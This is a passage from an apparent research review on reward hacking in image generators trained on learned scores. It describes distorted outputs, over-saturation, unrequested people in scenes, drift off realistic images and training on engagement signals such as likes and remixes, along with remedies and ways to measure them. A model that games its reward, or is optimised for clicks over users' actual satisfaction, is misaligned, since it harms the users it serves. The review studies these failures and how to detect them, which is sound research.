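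| Reward used in training | How the pictures changed | Clean picture scored higher / tied / lower |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, with less accurate objects and layout | 108 / 0 / 94 |
| Grounding DINO | Simpler scenes built around the named object, with less variety and realism | 46 / 143 / 13 |
| ORM | The same simplification | 39 / 149 / 14 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Steadier, more moderate gains, but still over-saturated and unrealistic | not tested as a pair |

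To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked eight scores during each run, including several that the training did not use. Models trained on the detector or on ORM improved on the score they were trained on, but their scores for beauty, human preference and technical quality fell. The model trained on HPS scored higher for beauty but lower for having the right objects in the right places. PickScore, another predictor of human preference, and UnifiedReward, which rates quality and prompt-matching together, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. In the HPS run, these measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

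Under every reward, the models drew distorted objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with such a fault, and checked which one each reward scored higher. HPS did barely better than chance, and the other two usually gave both pictures the same score (last column of the table). For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the faulty picture higher, at 0.299 against 0.280, and the detector gave both the maximum score. Training on these rewards therefore does little or nothing to discourage such faults.

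However, this doesn't prove that the training caused the deformities. Hong and colleagues report only that no reward meaningfully raised their measure of how free of faults the pictures were, not that the measure fell. On WISE, a benchmark that OpenAI's GPT-4o scores, the smaller model's realism rose under every reward, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. The evidence of harm is much clearer for the larger model. Training on HPS raised its beauty score from 0.55 to 0.65 but cut its realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and its overall score ended below the untrained model's.

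As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose an extra reward, ArtifactReward. They ask an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and the reward is the probability that it answers "no". They started with a simple question and about 200 labelled pictures. Software then repeatedly collected the pictures the model got wrong, rewrote the question in response, and kept the best versions. The final question lists faults to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

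ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to training raised realism on WISE with every reward and both model sizes. In the larger model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, above the untrained model's 0.55, but beauty fell from 0.65 to 0.58, losing some of its earlier gain. All these benchmark scores come from AI models, though, and ArtifactReward scored the faulty picture higher in 39 pairs. A model trained for longer could learn to exploit such errors.

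### When the training score and a held-out score part

A held-out score is one that researchers record during a run but do not train on. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, used PickScore as a held-out score while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For the reward, they used a new scoring network that they had trained on about 800,000 human comparisons. This network scores the compressed form of the image that the model works with, so it doesn't need a finished picture. In their comparison, a training step with this network used roughly half as much peak memory as one with a leading alternative.

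At first the two scores rose together. Later in the run, PickScore stalled or even declined, while the training score levelled off or fluctuated widely. By update 780, people were visibly appearing in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, and pictures had drifted toward an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues trace the unrequested people to the reward, which tended to be higher for pictures that contained a person. They don't explain where that tendency came from, but the preferred pictures in the 800,000 comparisons may have contained people more often.

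Liu and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in a separate experiment that used a different training method and ran for 150 updates. A developer who tested this reward only briefly might have approved it. The longer run only partly fits the definition of runaway optimisation, because the training score eventually stopped rising.

PickScore is also an imperfect check. Across four sets of human comparisons, it predicted people's choices 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the new reward used in training. Its only advantage as a check was that the image model had not been trained to raise it.

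Another experiment shows that results depend heavily on which score the researchers hold out for testing. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, they trained an image model on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits its caption, and tracked three other scores.

| Score | After 100 updates | After 200 | After 300 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03% | +3.4% | +6.6% | +7.3% |
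| ICT (fit with the prompt) | 0% | +0.3% | +4.5% | +6.2% |
| HPS (human preference) | 0% | −0.1% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| HP (human preference) | 0% | −0.05% | −1.0% | −4.4% |

Someone who held out only ICT would have concluded that the training was working, but either of the preference scores would have shown a decline. After 200 updates, when the CLIP score had risen by almost half its total gain, none of the scores clearly showed a problem.

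Human judgments can disagree with these scores even more sharply. Mao and colleagues trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, which rose from 21.70 to 22.82. They trained a second copy with a different reward, and its PickScore reached only 21.90. Expert evaluators preferred the second model's image quality in 93.5% of comparisons, so a developer choosing by PickScore would have released the one the experts liked less.

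### Where the faults come from

The simplest explanation is that the rewards are flawed. The Pareto-guided paper divides rewards into strong and weak ones by how often they correctly predict human choices, and argues that weak ones are easier to exploit. CLIP scores 60% and HPS 73% on this test, while ICT and HP score about 88%. The ranking should be treated with some caution because ICT and one of the two sets of test pictures come from earlier work by the same lead author.

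The Pareto-guided paper also argues that developers ignore differences between prompts. The highest score that a good picture can reach is much higher for some prompts than for others, but common methods push every prompt toward the same target $C$:

$$L = C - \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k$ are the rewards and $w_k$ their weights. The constant $C$ has no effect on training because it disappears when the loss is differentiated. The loss has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing the score up even after the pictures for a prompt are as good as the model can make them. After that, the model can raise the score only by exploiting errors in the rewards.

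A second explanation involves the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. During training, Flow-GRPO adds random noise that is not added when ordinary users generate pictures. If some of that noise remains in the finished picture, the scoring network rates a slightly different image from the one a user would get, and the model may learn from that difference. Mao and colleagues cite later work that refines the added noise to make training more stable.

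But sampler noise can't be the whole explanation, because reward hacking also occurs without it. It occurs in Janus-Pro, which has no denoising steps. The Pareto-guided experiments used the slope of the reward to update the image model's weights directly, without the random steps that GRPO needs, and the models trained on a single reward collapsed quickly. Some researchers had suspected that using the slope directly made reward hacking likely, and that reinforcement learning would be safer. Hong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found reward hacking under reinforcement learning, so changing the training method does not remove the problem.

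Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. Most arrangements of pixels look like static. Realistic pictures occupy a very small part of the space of all arrangements, and mathematicians often imagine that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. An ideal update would move the model's output along this surface toward pictures people prefer. Manifold drift occurs when an update pushes the output off the surface.

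Han and colleagues study a method called FlowDPO, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\big\|v_\theta(x_t^{w})-u^{w}\big\|^2-\big\|v_\theta(x_t^{l})-u^{l}\big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted direction, $u$ is the correct direction, and $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing pictures. The first term makes the network better at producing the winner. The second makes it worse at producing the loser, and there are many ways to get worse, most of which do not lead to a realistic picture.

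One test used points on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions and a dip as the region to avoid. With a weak pull toward the original model, FlowDPO put 92% of its points in the preferred regions when seen from above, but none of them lay on the surface. Training only on the winners put 93.6% in the preferred regions and kept 88.3% of all points on the surface. Because this second method closely resembles retraining on the pictures people pick, the result suggests that a service that learns only from those pictures may avoid some of the distortion caused by also training the model away from rejected ones, although it would still lose variety.

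Han and colleagues also prove that a small update moves a point off the surface if any part of the movement is at right angles to the surface. Almost any update to a real network meets this condition, so the proof shows that drift is possible but not how much to expect. The toy experiment is better evidence of the amount of drift, at least for FlowDPO.

Drift away from realistic images and flawed rewards probably cause different faults. A person merged with a bear is not a realistic picture, so drift is a plausible cause. The original model could already draw anime portraits and unrequested bystanders well. The reward made those pictures more common, and keeping the model close to realistic images would not have prevented that.

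### What the remedies cost

Researchers have measured the effect of the KL penalty in several of these experiments, and their results differ considerably. In the table below, GenEval tests whether the requested objects appear as described, and text accuracy measures how correctly the model draws requested words. Mao and colleagues trained separate models for PickScore and text accuracy. Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only for text, so its GenEval scores show the side effects of that training.

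| Experiment and measure | Before training | Trained without a KL penalty | Trained with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 21.84 |
| Mao and colleagues, text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Han and colleagues, text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Han and colleagues, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

In tests by Mao and colleagues, the penalty left the model with about an eighth of its gain in PickScore and two thirds of its gain in text accuracy, and they report that the pictures also looked worse. They argue that a large penalty stops the model from learning, while a small one does not prevent reward hacking. Han and colleagues found almost the opposite for text. Their unpenalised model had drifted so far that it did poorly even at the task it was trained for, and the penalty improved both scores. They still found the pictures noticeably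 worse with the penalty than before training. In their toy test, the penalty brought 87% of points back to the surface, but the share in the preferred regions fell from 92% to 52%.

The two papers use different training methods. Each promotes an alternative to the KL penalty, so neither team had much reason to search for the best penalty weight. Liu and colleagues report that the KL penalty and tighter clipping delayed reward hacking, but give no figures for the delay. The results support using a penalty, but a developer would have to tune it for each reward and check the images as well as the scores.

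The alternative from Han and colleagues also trains the model toward the preferred picture in each pair. It raised text accuracy to 0.87 and GenEval slightly, to 0.65. Training only on the preferred pictures gave a higher GenEval score (0.70) but lower text accuracy (0.74). People compared the results on only 30 prompts and generally preferred the new method's visual quality.

Mao and colleagues propose an adversarial reward, which changes as the image model changes. They collect high-quality reference pictures and compare their average score with that of the model's pictures. If the model's pictures score higher, the researchers take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the scoring network to tell the two sets apart. A trick that raises the score stops working once the retrained network can recognise it.

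This kept nearly all of the gain in PickScore, at 22.78, and its pictures won 70% of comparisons for image quality against those from the model trained on the fixed PickScore. But image quality was still somewhat lower than the original model's. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a reward built on DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and trained the reward to distinguish the references from the model's pictures. The model trained with this reward was the one that won the 93.5% of comparisons, and it beat the original on beauty, quality and fit with the prompt.

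The adversarial reward requires training a second network throughout the run. In the DINO version, the scoring part of that network was updated ten times for every update of the image model. The reward also needs reference pictures, which came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model. Imitation probably doesn't explain all of it, because the method beat ordinary training on reference pictures in over 70% of comparisons for beauty and quality. As few as 200 references were enough in one test. The references also set the style, and a model trained with anime references learned to draw anime, so a developer who anchors a live service this way is choosing its style for the users.

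Combining rewards makes it harder for a flaw in one of them to dominate, but some rewards are usually easier to raise than others. When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with text accuracy, text accuracy reached 0.91 while PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its starting point. Hong and colleagues still saw over-saturated pictures when they added the object detector to HPS.

The Pareto-guided experiments measured the share of pictures that beat the original model's on all four rewards at once. Training on weighted combinations of the four produced a share of 12% to 13%, and training on HP alone produced 14%, so adding weak rewards to a strong one did not help on this measure. The paper's proposed method reached 17%. It makes 50 pictures per prompt in advance to estimate how high the scores can reasonably go, and uses the best of them as a target, so each prompt has its own stopping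 point. Human evaluators preferred its pictures to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, and to the HP-only model's in 61%.

Making the pictures in advance took two hours, about 12% of the training time. The method also has GPT-4o inspect pictures at regular intervals for early signs of reward hacking. If GPT-4o finds any, the software drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the inspections made up 0.4% of the training cost. Inspection is probably the easiest of these remedies to add to a live service, but it is reliable only for faults that the inspecting model recognises.

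### Replacing the fixed score with live users

A continuously updated service could use the same training methods, with rewards based on users' reactions. If it trained a reward model on those reactions, the image model would be training against a fixed score until the developer refitted the reward model. The flaws found in the laboratory could then appear between one refit and the next.

A popular service would have little trouble getting enough data. Liu and colleagues used 576 pictures per update, or about 450,000 by update 780. Drift depends more on the number of training updates than on the number of days. One release can contain hundreds of updates, so a service's model could drift all the way to adding unrequested bystanders in a single release, or do so over months.

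Live users might also correct some of the faults. HPS can't reliably tell a normal hand from a deformed one, but many users would notice and choose another picture. Refitting the reward model on those choices would lower the scores of pictures with deformed hands. The adversarial reward is the nearest laboratory equivalent, because the scoring network keeps learning from the image model's latest output. But it also learns from reference pictures that the researchers selected, whereas a service would rely on clicks. If users click before they notice an extra finger, the refitted reward model wouldn't penalize it either.

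The human evaluators in these experiments only judged finished models, and their choices were not used in training. They did not return the next day, tire of a style, change their prompts or cancel a subscription. The experiments therefore can't show how fast a live service would drift, or whether its users would correct the drift.

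## Experiments that adapt image generation to live human choices

In some experiments, a person replaces the scoring network. The person judges a batch of pictures, and the system changes before making the next batch. After a handful to about a thousand judgments, these systems produce pictures closer to what the person had in mind. But only one of them, HERO, changes the model's weights. The sessions are also too short and closely supervised to provide much evidence about drift toward engagement.

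### HERO: fine-tuning on one person's judgments

The experiment closest to continuous updating comes from Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one person and one prompt at a time, in repeated rounds:

1. The model makes a batch of pictures, usually 64. The evaluator marks each one as good or bad and picks the best.
2. A small network learns to describe pictures so that the good ones resemble the best one and the bad ones don't.
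3. Each picture's reward is its similarity to the best one, and the software uses these rewards to update a low-rank adapter.
4. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good pictures.

In the second step, take the best picture $b$, a good picture $g$ and a bad picture $h$. Training reduces

$$\max\big(s(b,h)-s(b,g)+0.5,\;0\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two descriptions, from −1 to 1. The loss reaches zero once the good picture is more similar to the best one than the bad picture is, by at least 0.5. (The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would push good pictures away from the best one and is presumably a misprint.)

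Turning labels into a continuous reward gives a nearly perfect picture a higher score than a barely acceptable one. On one task, the success rate was 91% with the continuous reward and 78% when good pictures got a reward of 1 and bad ones got 0.

In the fourth step, half of the new pictures start near the best picture's noise and the rest near the noise of the good ones. Starting all of them near the best picture's noise made training less stable and sometimes left the model stuck on a mediocre result.

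Three evaluators each gave 512 labels per task over eight rounds. They spent about half a second on each picture, so the labels for one task take around five minutes. The table compares HERO with the original model and three alternatives. In the first, GPT-4 writes a more detailed prompt. The second, DreamBooth, fine-tunes the model on four example pictures that the evaluator chose. The third trains the model against PickScore for 50 rounds, with no live feedback.

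| Prompt | Original model | GPT-4 prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore training | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains viewed from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

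A fifth task was to draw a normal hand. With 1,152 labels, HERO raised the success rate from 11.9% to 34.2%. An earlier method, D3PO, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33.3%.

The table probably overstates the improvement from training the weights alone. HERO's final pictures also started from the saved noise, so someone starting from fresh noise might see less improvement. The person who trained a model also judged its pictures, and could have been lenient. HERO's lead over DreamBooth on the narcissus task may not be real, because DreamBooth reached 95% in a separate trial with the same prompt wording.

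The tests also fit the earlier point that a tendency learned on one prompt can spread to others. On the train-window task, one evaluator liked green scenery and another liked snow. When Hiranaka and colleagues prompted the two resulting models for a hiker looking at mountains, each model's images still reflected its evaluator's preference. In another test, training on a single suggestive prompt to reduce nudity raised the share of safe pictures on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. The researchers reused the saved noise in both tests, so changes to the models' weights may not account for the whole effect.

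In the PickScore column, fifty rounds of training on a general measure of preference did not improve results for the train-window prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest this is because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. A service that trained on average clicks could fail users with unusual requests for the same reason.

### Systems that leave the weights alone

*FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) changes only the information available to the model while it generates an image. Image models have attention layers, which let each part of a picture use information from the other parts. FABRIC adds noise to a liked picture until it is as noisy as the one in progress, runs it through the network, and feeds the result to those layers. Disliked pictures go into a second calculation, and the sampler steers the image away from its result.

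FABRIC's tests used software in place of human users. In one test, the model made three batches of four pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, and the software, HPS, marked one picture in each batch as liked and one as disliked. The third batch therefore depended on only four judgments. From the second batch on, the pictures had higher PickScores than those from the same model without feedback.

In another test, software marked as liked whichever picture was most similar to a target image. The output moved closer to the target but became much less varied as soon as there was any feedback. Randomly dropping 30% of the words in the prompt restored variety but made the pictures worse. So a generator's output can narrow sharply without any change to its weights, although in this case deleting the feedback would undo the narrowing.

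Google's PASTA changes the prompt instead. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, kept the image model fixed and had a language model write 25 more detailed versions of the user's prompt. A trained selector picks four of them, and the image model draws four pictures for each. The user chooses one set of four, and the process repeats for five turns. The selector rates a group of prompts $P$ by the average of their individual values:

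$$q(h,P)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{p\in P} f(h,p)$$

Here $h$ is the session history and $f$ is the predicted benefit of showing prompt $p$. All users get the same selector, which was trained beforehand. Only the history changes during a session, so PASTA adapts to each user without carrying anything it learns over to the next user.

PASTA's training data combined more than 7,000 five-turn sessions from about 100 paid raters with more than 30,000 simulated sessions. To build the simulated users, Nabati and colleagues trained a model that sorts people into types by taste, such as a liking for animals or food. Its accuracy stopped improving at around 16 types, when it predicted about 70% of the raters' judgments. The same model also supplied the rewards for the real sessions, so PASTA learned to raise a predicted satisfaction score, much like an image model trained against a reward model.

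Raters then compared PASTA with the same language model before this training. According to the paper, training on real sessions alone improved on this baseline, while training on simulated sessions alone made the results slightly worse. *A collaborative approach to image generation* (Tennenholtz and Boutilier, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, instead reports that the version trained on real sessions did not beat the baseline. In both accounts, combining real and simulated sessions worked best.

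The paper and the blog post also differ on the main result. The paper reports an "85% relative improvement" in direct comparisons of the final pictures, while the blog post reports that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's pictures. If the paper's figure means that PASTA won 1.85 times as often as the baseline, its share of wins was only about 65%. On the same reading, the 20% improvement that the paper reports for a second image model, Flux, corresponds to a share of about 55%. PASTA's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

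A simpler way to adapt the prompt comes from search engines. In relevance feedback, a user marks some results as relevant and the software revises the query. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, applied this to image generation with a list of 26 visual features, such as art style, layout and brightness. The user likes or dislikes each of eight pictures, and a vision-language model records their features. For a feature value such as "watercolour", the software computes an odds ratio:

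$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{A\,D}{B\,C}$$

$A$ and $B$ count the liked and disliked pictures that are watercolours, and $C$ and $D$ count the liked and disliked pictures that are not. Each count starts at 1 to avoid division by zero. Suppose the first round has four watercolours, of which the user likes three, and four realistic pictures, of which the user likes one. The ratio for watercolour is $(4\times4)/(2\times2)=4$, and for realism it is 1/4. The software picks each style with probability proportional to its ratio. With 15 styles on the list, the chance of watercolour rises from 7% to 23%, so most of the next prompts would still use other styles.

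The method settles broad features such as style first, then composition and colour, and finally fine details. Fifteen participants each tried to reproduce ten target images. They needed an average of 11.2 rounds, or about 90 pictures, compared with 13.9 rounds using APPO, an earlier method in which a language model infers the user's taste from the whole history. The final pictures were also closer to the targets. The main weakness is that the software can't learn a preference for anything outside its fixed list of features.

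### Why short sessions leave little room for drift

Image generators can drift toward engagement only if what people react to differs from what they want. The instructions in these experiments mostly remove that difference. HERO gave its evaluators written criteria, such as a hand with exactly five fingers and one thumb. PASTA's raters chose the set whose best picture came closest to their original idea. Wang and colleagues told participants to avoid choosing a picture for a single appealing detail and to keep the same preference throughout. On a real service, such details probably account for many clicks.

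Nabati and colleagues base PASTA's simulated users on the assumption that people choose whatever they prefer. They acknowledge that a picture's position and earlier interactions can also affect choices, but leave these effects out of the model. Such a simulator could not reveal that a system had learned to attract clicks at the expense of satisfaction, no matter how many sessions were simulated.

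The number of rounds also affects what an experiment can detect. Most pictures were failures at the start of HERO's tasks, so eight or nine rounds went largely into removing them. A session that ends once the user has a good picture would miss any later decline in satisfaction, like the one in the example of broken, quiet and lurid pictures.

These studies also give no one a reason to keep the user busy. Wang and colleagues count fewer rounds as better because the participant found the picture sooner, whereas a company that measures engagement may count extra rounds as a success.

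### What a longer experiment would have to measure

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have updated an image model on live users' reactions over many rounds. The nearest large experiment, *What to Edit Next* (2026), tested systems that suggest what to do next with a picture. Researchers randomly assigned millions of Qwen app users to each system for 14 days. Each user kept the same system throughout, and nothing else differed between the groups.

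The experiment mainly measured how often people clicked a suggestion, how often they took an image away, and how many conversation turns they had. All three rose compared with the control group. Taking an image away is probably the best sign of satisfaction, since it suggests the user had a use for the picture. More turns could mean that people were enjoying themselves or that they couldn't get the picture they wanted. The researchers also tracked negative feedback, and any worsening blocked a launch, regardless of engagement.

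A test of continuous updating could use the same random assignment with three groups. One group would use a frozen model, another a model updated on clicks, and the third a model updated just as often on deliberate ratings. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of training on engagement from the effect of frequent updates. Each updated model would have to learn only from its own group, because otherwise one group's clicks would affect the pictures shown to another.

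For every version, the researchers would record clicks and two independent measures: blind comparisons with the original model's pictures, and follow-up surveys asking users whether they had used their pictures. If clicks kept rising while those measures fell, this would meet the first two conditions for runaway optimisation. To test the third, the researchers would let the updates continue for a while after satisfaction began to fall, within limits agreed in advance, to see whether users' own reactions reversed the decline. Stopping the experiment at the first increase in complaints would protect users but cut that test short.

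Fourteen days could be long enough or far too short, depending on how often the generator is updated. Updating every five hours gives about 67 rounds, more than it took for one style to take over in the two-style example, while updating daily gives only 14. The follow-up surveys would also have to include everyone assigned to a group, even people who had since left the service.

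## What engagement data reward in an image

Evaluators in the live-choice experiments were told to judge each picture against a clear goal. People scrolling through a feed have no such instructions, and their clicks, likes and shares may reward different things. Researchers have trained image models on such reactions, real or simulated, and the models score higher on predicted engagement. But none of the three studies below posted the trained model's pictures and counted real people's reactions.

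### A 2017 model trained on simulated reactions

*Improving image generative models with human interactions* (Lampinen, So and colleagues, 2017) described a system built at Google around a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to make pictures while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. This generator drew landscapes only 64 pixels wide. The researchers wanted to raise its "positive interaction rate", which could summarise star ratings, or the clicks, shares and viewing time of a web page that used the picture as a background.

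They trained a reward model to predict the rate from 1,000 pictures, each with 1,000 simulated viewings. The generator then trained for 50,000 steps to raise the average of

$$\log P\big(\text{discriminator judges } G(z) \text{ real}\big) + 1000\,R\big(G(z)\big)$$

where $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the picture made from it and $R$ is the predicted interaction rate. The first term keeps the pictures realistic, much as a KL penalty keeps a diffusion model close to its reference.

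The users were simulated, and liked either a particular colour or whatever strongly activated chosen parts of an image-recognition network. Simple preferences were easy to satisfy, sometimes by a shortcut. For example, when users wanted red on one side of the picture and green on the other, the pictures mainly became less blue. The pictures also often became less varied. Gains were largest where the original pictures differed most in interaction rate, which fits the variance rule in the theory of the curated loop.

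Lampinen and colleagues also tried a second round, using simulated reactions to the updated generator's pictures. Models trained on simple visual features improved again, but by less, and many trained on complex features got worse. Two rounds are too few to show long-term drift, and simulated users can't show which images real users would click on.

### What predicts likes on a company's picture

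In *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025) used real reactions to tweets. They collected 168 million tweets that 10,135 company accounts posted between 2007 and January 2023, then filtered them to build EngagingImageNet, a dataset of 365,129 tweets from 592 accounts over five years.

They measured engagement by likes, rescaled from 0 to 100 within each account so that famous brands did not automatically score higher. They then tested how well five standard scores predicted it: PickScore, HPS, CLIP, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score. ImageReward is another predictor of human preference, and Aesthetic Score, as Hong and colleagues explain, is a small network that estimates beauty from CLIP's description of a picture. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If a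 score and the likes both followed bell curves with correlation $\rho$, the score would pick the more-liked of two pictures with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.07 gives about 52%, barely better than tossing a coin.

Khurana and colleagues then trained their own predictor, EngageNet, by fine-tuning a vision-language model on the pictures and their likes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with likes, or about 71% on the same conversion. EngageNet also receives the account name, the posting date and a description of the picture, and without the name and date the correlation fell to 0.45. The researchers didn't test a version without the picture, so it is unclear how much the picture itself contributes.

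The popular pictures had slightly higher Aesthetic Scores on average than the unpopular ones, so the low correlations of the standard scores do not mean that people liked bad pictures. PickScore and HPS were trained on choices between pictures made for the same prompt, whereas this test compared pictures of different products, such as one company's handbag and another's laptop.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to compare similar pictures from the same account that had received very different numbers of likes, to see what the popular ones had in common. More likes were associated with prominent branding and bright, dynamic backgrounds for the jeweller Bulgari, a clear focus on the product for Gucci, and natural light and greenery for Airbnb. These are an AI model's descriptions of selected pairs, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that different audiences reward different things. *Designed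 to Spread* (2025) takes a more uniform approach, using software that writes image prompts around eight visual features, including brightness and colourfulness, to make a picture spread further.

### Training a generator to earn likes

The simplest of the three methods that Khurana and colleagues tried replaces the prompt with the most similar caption from a popular picture, without changing the image model. A plain living room might gain large windows, for example. The paper reports that predicted engagement rose by 12.4% on average, but that average includes real photographs, where the rise was 37.7%. For the 13 image models alone, the average is about 10.5%.

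The second method fine-tunes the model on popular pictures, which resembles one round of the curated loop with the pictures chosen by strangers' likes. The third uses reinforcement learning with EngageNet's prediction as the reward. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from popular tweets.

| Version of the model | Predicted engagement (0–100) | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
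| Original | 56.1 | 5.20 |
| Fine-tuned on popular pictures | 62.0 | 4.81 |
| Reinforcement learning with EngageNet | 58.3 | 5.18 |

Fine-tuning raised predicted engagement by about 10%, but the Aesthetic Score fell. Imitating company photographs probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the real popular pictures score 5.10.

A larger model, SDXL, gained far more from fine-tuning when it made small pictures, with its score rising from 48.9 to 73.9. Much of this gain may only have offset the smaller picture size. On captions from unpopular tweets, the fine-tuned small-picture version scored 48.3, while ordinary SDXL scored 49.1 without fine-tuning.

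All these predictions come from EngageNet-Oracle, a version of EngageNet trained on the whole dataset, including the test pictures. It is a poor independent check because it probably makes many of the same mistakes as the reward model. Another of the team's engagement scores measures how closely a picture's colours and objects match those predicted for a popular post. That score fell slightly after fine-tuning on popular pictures, from 242.5 to 239.0.

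Khurana and colleagues ran a human study, but it used pictures from three existing models, not from the models they had trained for engagement. Participants chose the more appealing and engaging picture in each pair, and their choices agreed with EngageNet's ranking 64% of the time. This result gives some support to EngageNet's rankings but does not show that engagement training worked.

The fine-tuned model also used advertising techniques, such as appeals to social identity, more than the original did. The training pictures came from companies' marketing accounts, and the researchers did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same companies' unpopular pictures. The apparent drift toward persuasion may therefore come from imitating advertisements in general and have little to do with likes.

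### Reuse as a signal

In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) measured popularity by an action that takes more effort than a like. Users of Picsart, an online picture editor, can "remix" a picture that someone else has shared by working it into their own. The researchers counted a generated picture as popular if it was among the 1% most remixed over ten months, or if a leading Picsart artist had remixed it. They counted a picture as unpopular if nobody had remixed it despite plenty of views.

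Social Reward is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which of two pictures made from the same prompt was popular. Its dataset has about 3 million pairs, each with one popular and one unpopular picture, and reflects the choices of 1.5 million users. Social Reward was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore and 59.4% for HPS. The two older scorers did better here than on company tweets, but this test was easier because it compared extremes of popularity within a single prompt.

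Reuse probably favours pictures that are useful for making other pictures. Backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion are unusually common among the prompts, which also include a golden frame on a black background. A detailed, finished scene might get fewer remixes even if it is a better picture.

Isajanyan and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the highest- and lowest-scoring of a million user-made pictures. They labeled the low-scoring ones so that they could later steer the model away from them. Ordinary web pictures made up half the training data, to keep the model from drifting too far. The fine-tuned model beat the original on Social Reward for 75.6% of prompts and on Aesthetic Score for more than 70%. But it beat the original on CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, for only about 43%.

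The researchers suggest that users accept a looser match to the prompt in return for a picture that is easier to edit. But the person who writes a prompt is usually not the one who remixes the result, so training on reuse could help remixers and hurt prompt writers. Popular Picsart creators compared pictures chosen by Social Reward and PickScore, and more often expected Social Reward's choices to become popular. The researchers evaluated the fine-tuned model only with automatic scores.

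### What else affects the count

Likes depend on much more than the picture. A company with millions of followers gets more likes, so Khurana and colleagues rescaled them within each account. Their filters may have undone part of this correction. The filters kept tweets from an account's least popular 60% only if they had more than 20 likes, and from its top 10% only if they had more than 40. If a small account usually gets ten likes a tweet, the filters remove most of its tweets and keep only its most popular ones. EngageNet could then predict a high score from the account's name alone. The date could also help it predict the score if an account gained followers over the five years.

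Picsart's data have fewer of these problems. All the generated pictures appeared under the same public profile, so they had the same audience of followers, and the unpopular ones had enough views to have a fair chance of attracting engagement.

Ranking software also affects which pictures people see. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. Low visibility can also be the reason a tweet gets few likes. A picture that happens to get a few early likes may therefore end up with far more likes than an equally appealing one, and a model trained on the totals would learn to copy the first picture.

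Dividing reactions by views removes part of this effect. Khurana and colleagues tried to predict how many favourites a picture on the photo-sharing site Flickr received per view. After further training on 15,000 Flickr pictures, EngageNet reached a correlation of 0.53, while the same vision-language model without the Twitter training reached 0.23. EngageNet had therefore probably learned something from company tweets that applies more widely, although it also received upload dates and descriptions in this test.

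Neither study of real reactions measures novelty. A picture may attract likes because it stands out from the images around it, and that advantage shrinks once a generator has made thousands of similar ones. A continuously updated model might therefore move from one fashion to the next rather than drift steadily in one direction.

An image service can avoid several of these confounds by learning only from choices among pictures it displays together. When a user picks one of four pictures for a prompt, all four have the same audience, posting time and caption. The order of the pictures can still affect the choice, and so can details that stand out in a small preview. Likes on pictures that users share elsewhere have all the problems of the Twitter data.

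### When engagement and stated preference part

Even clean engagement data may not match what people say they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The best evidence on how the two differ comes from social media feeds, which mostly contain posts that people wrote.

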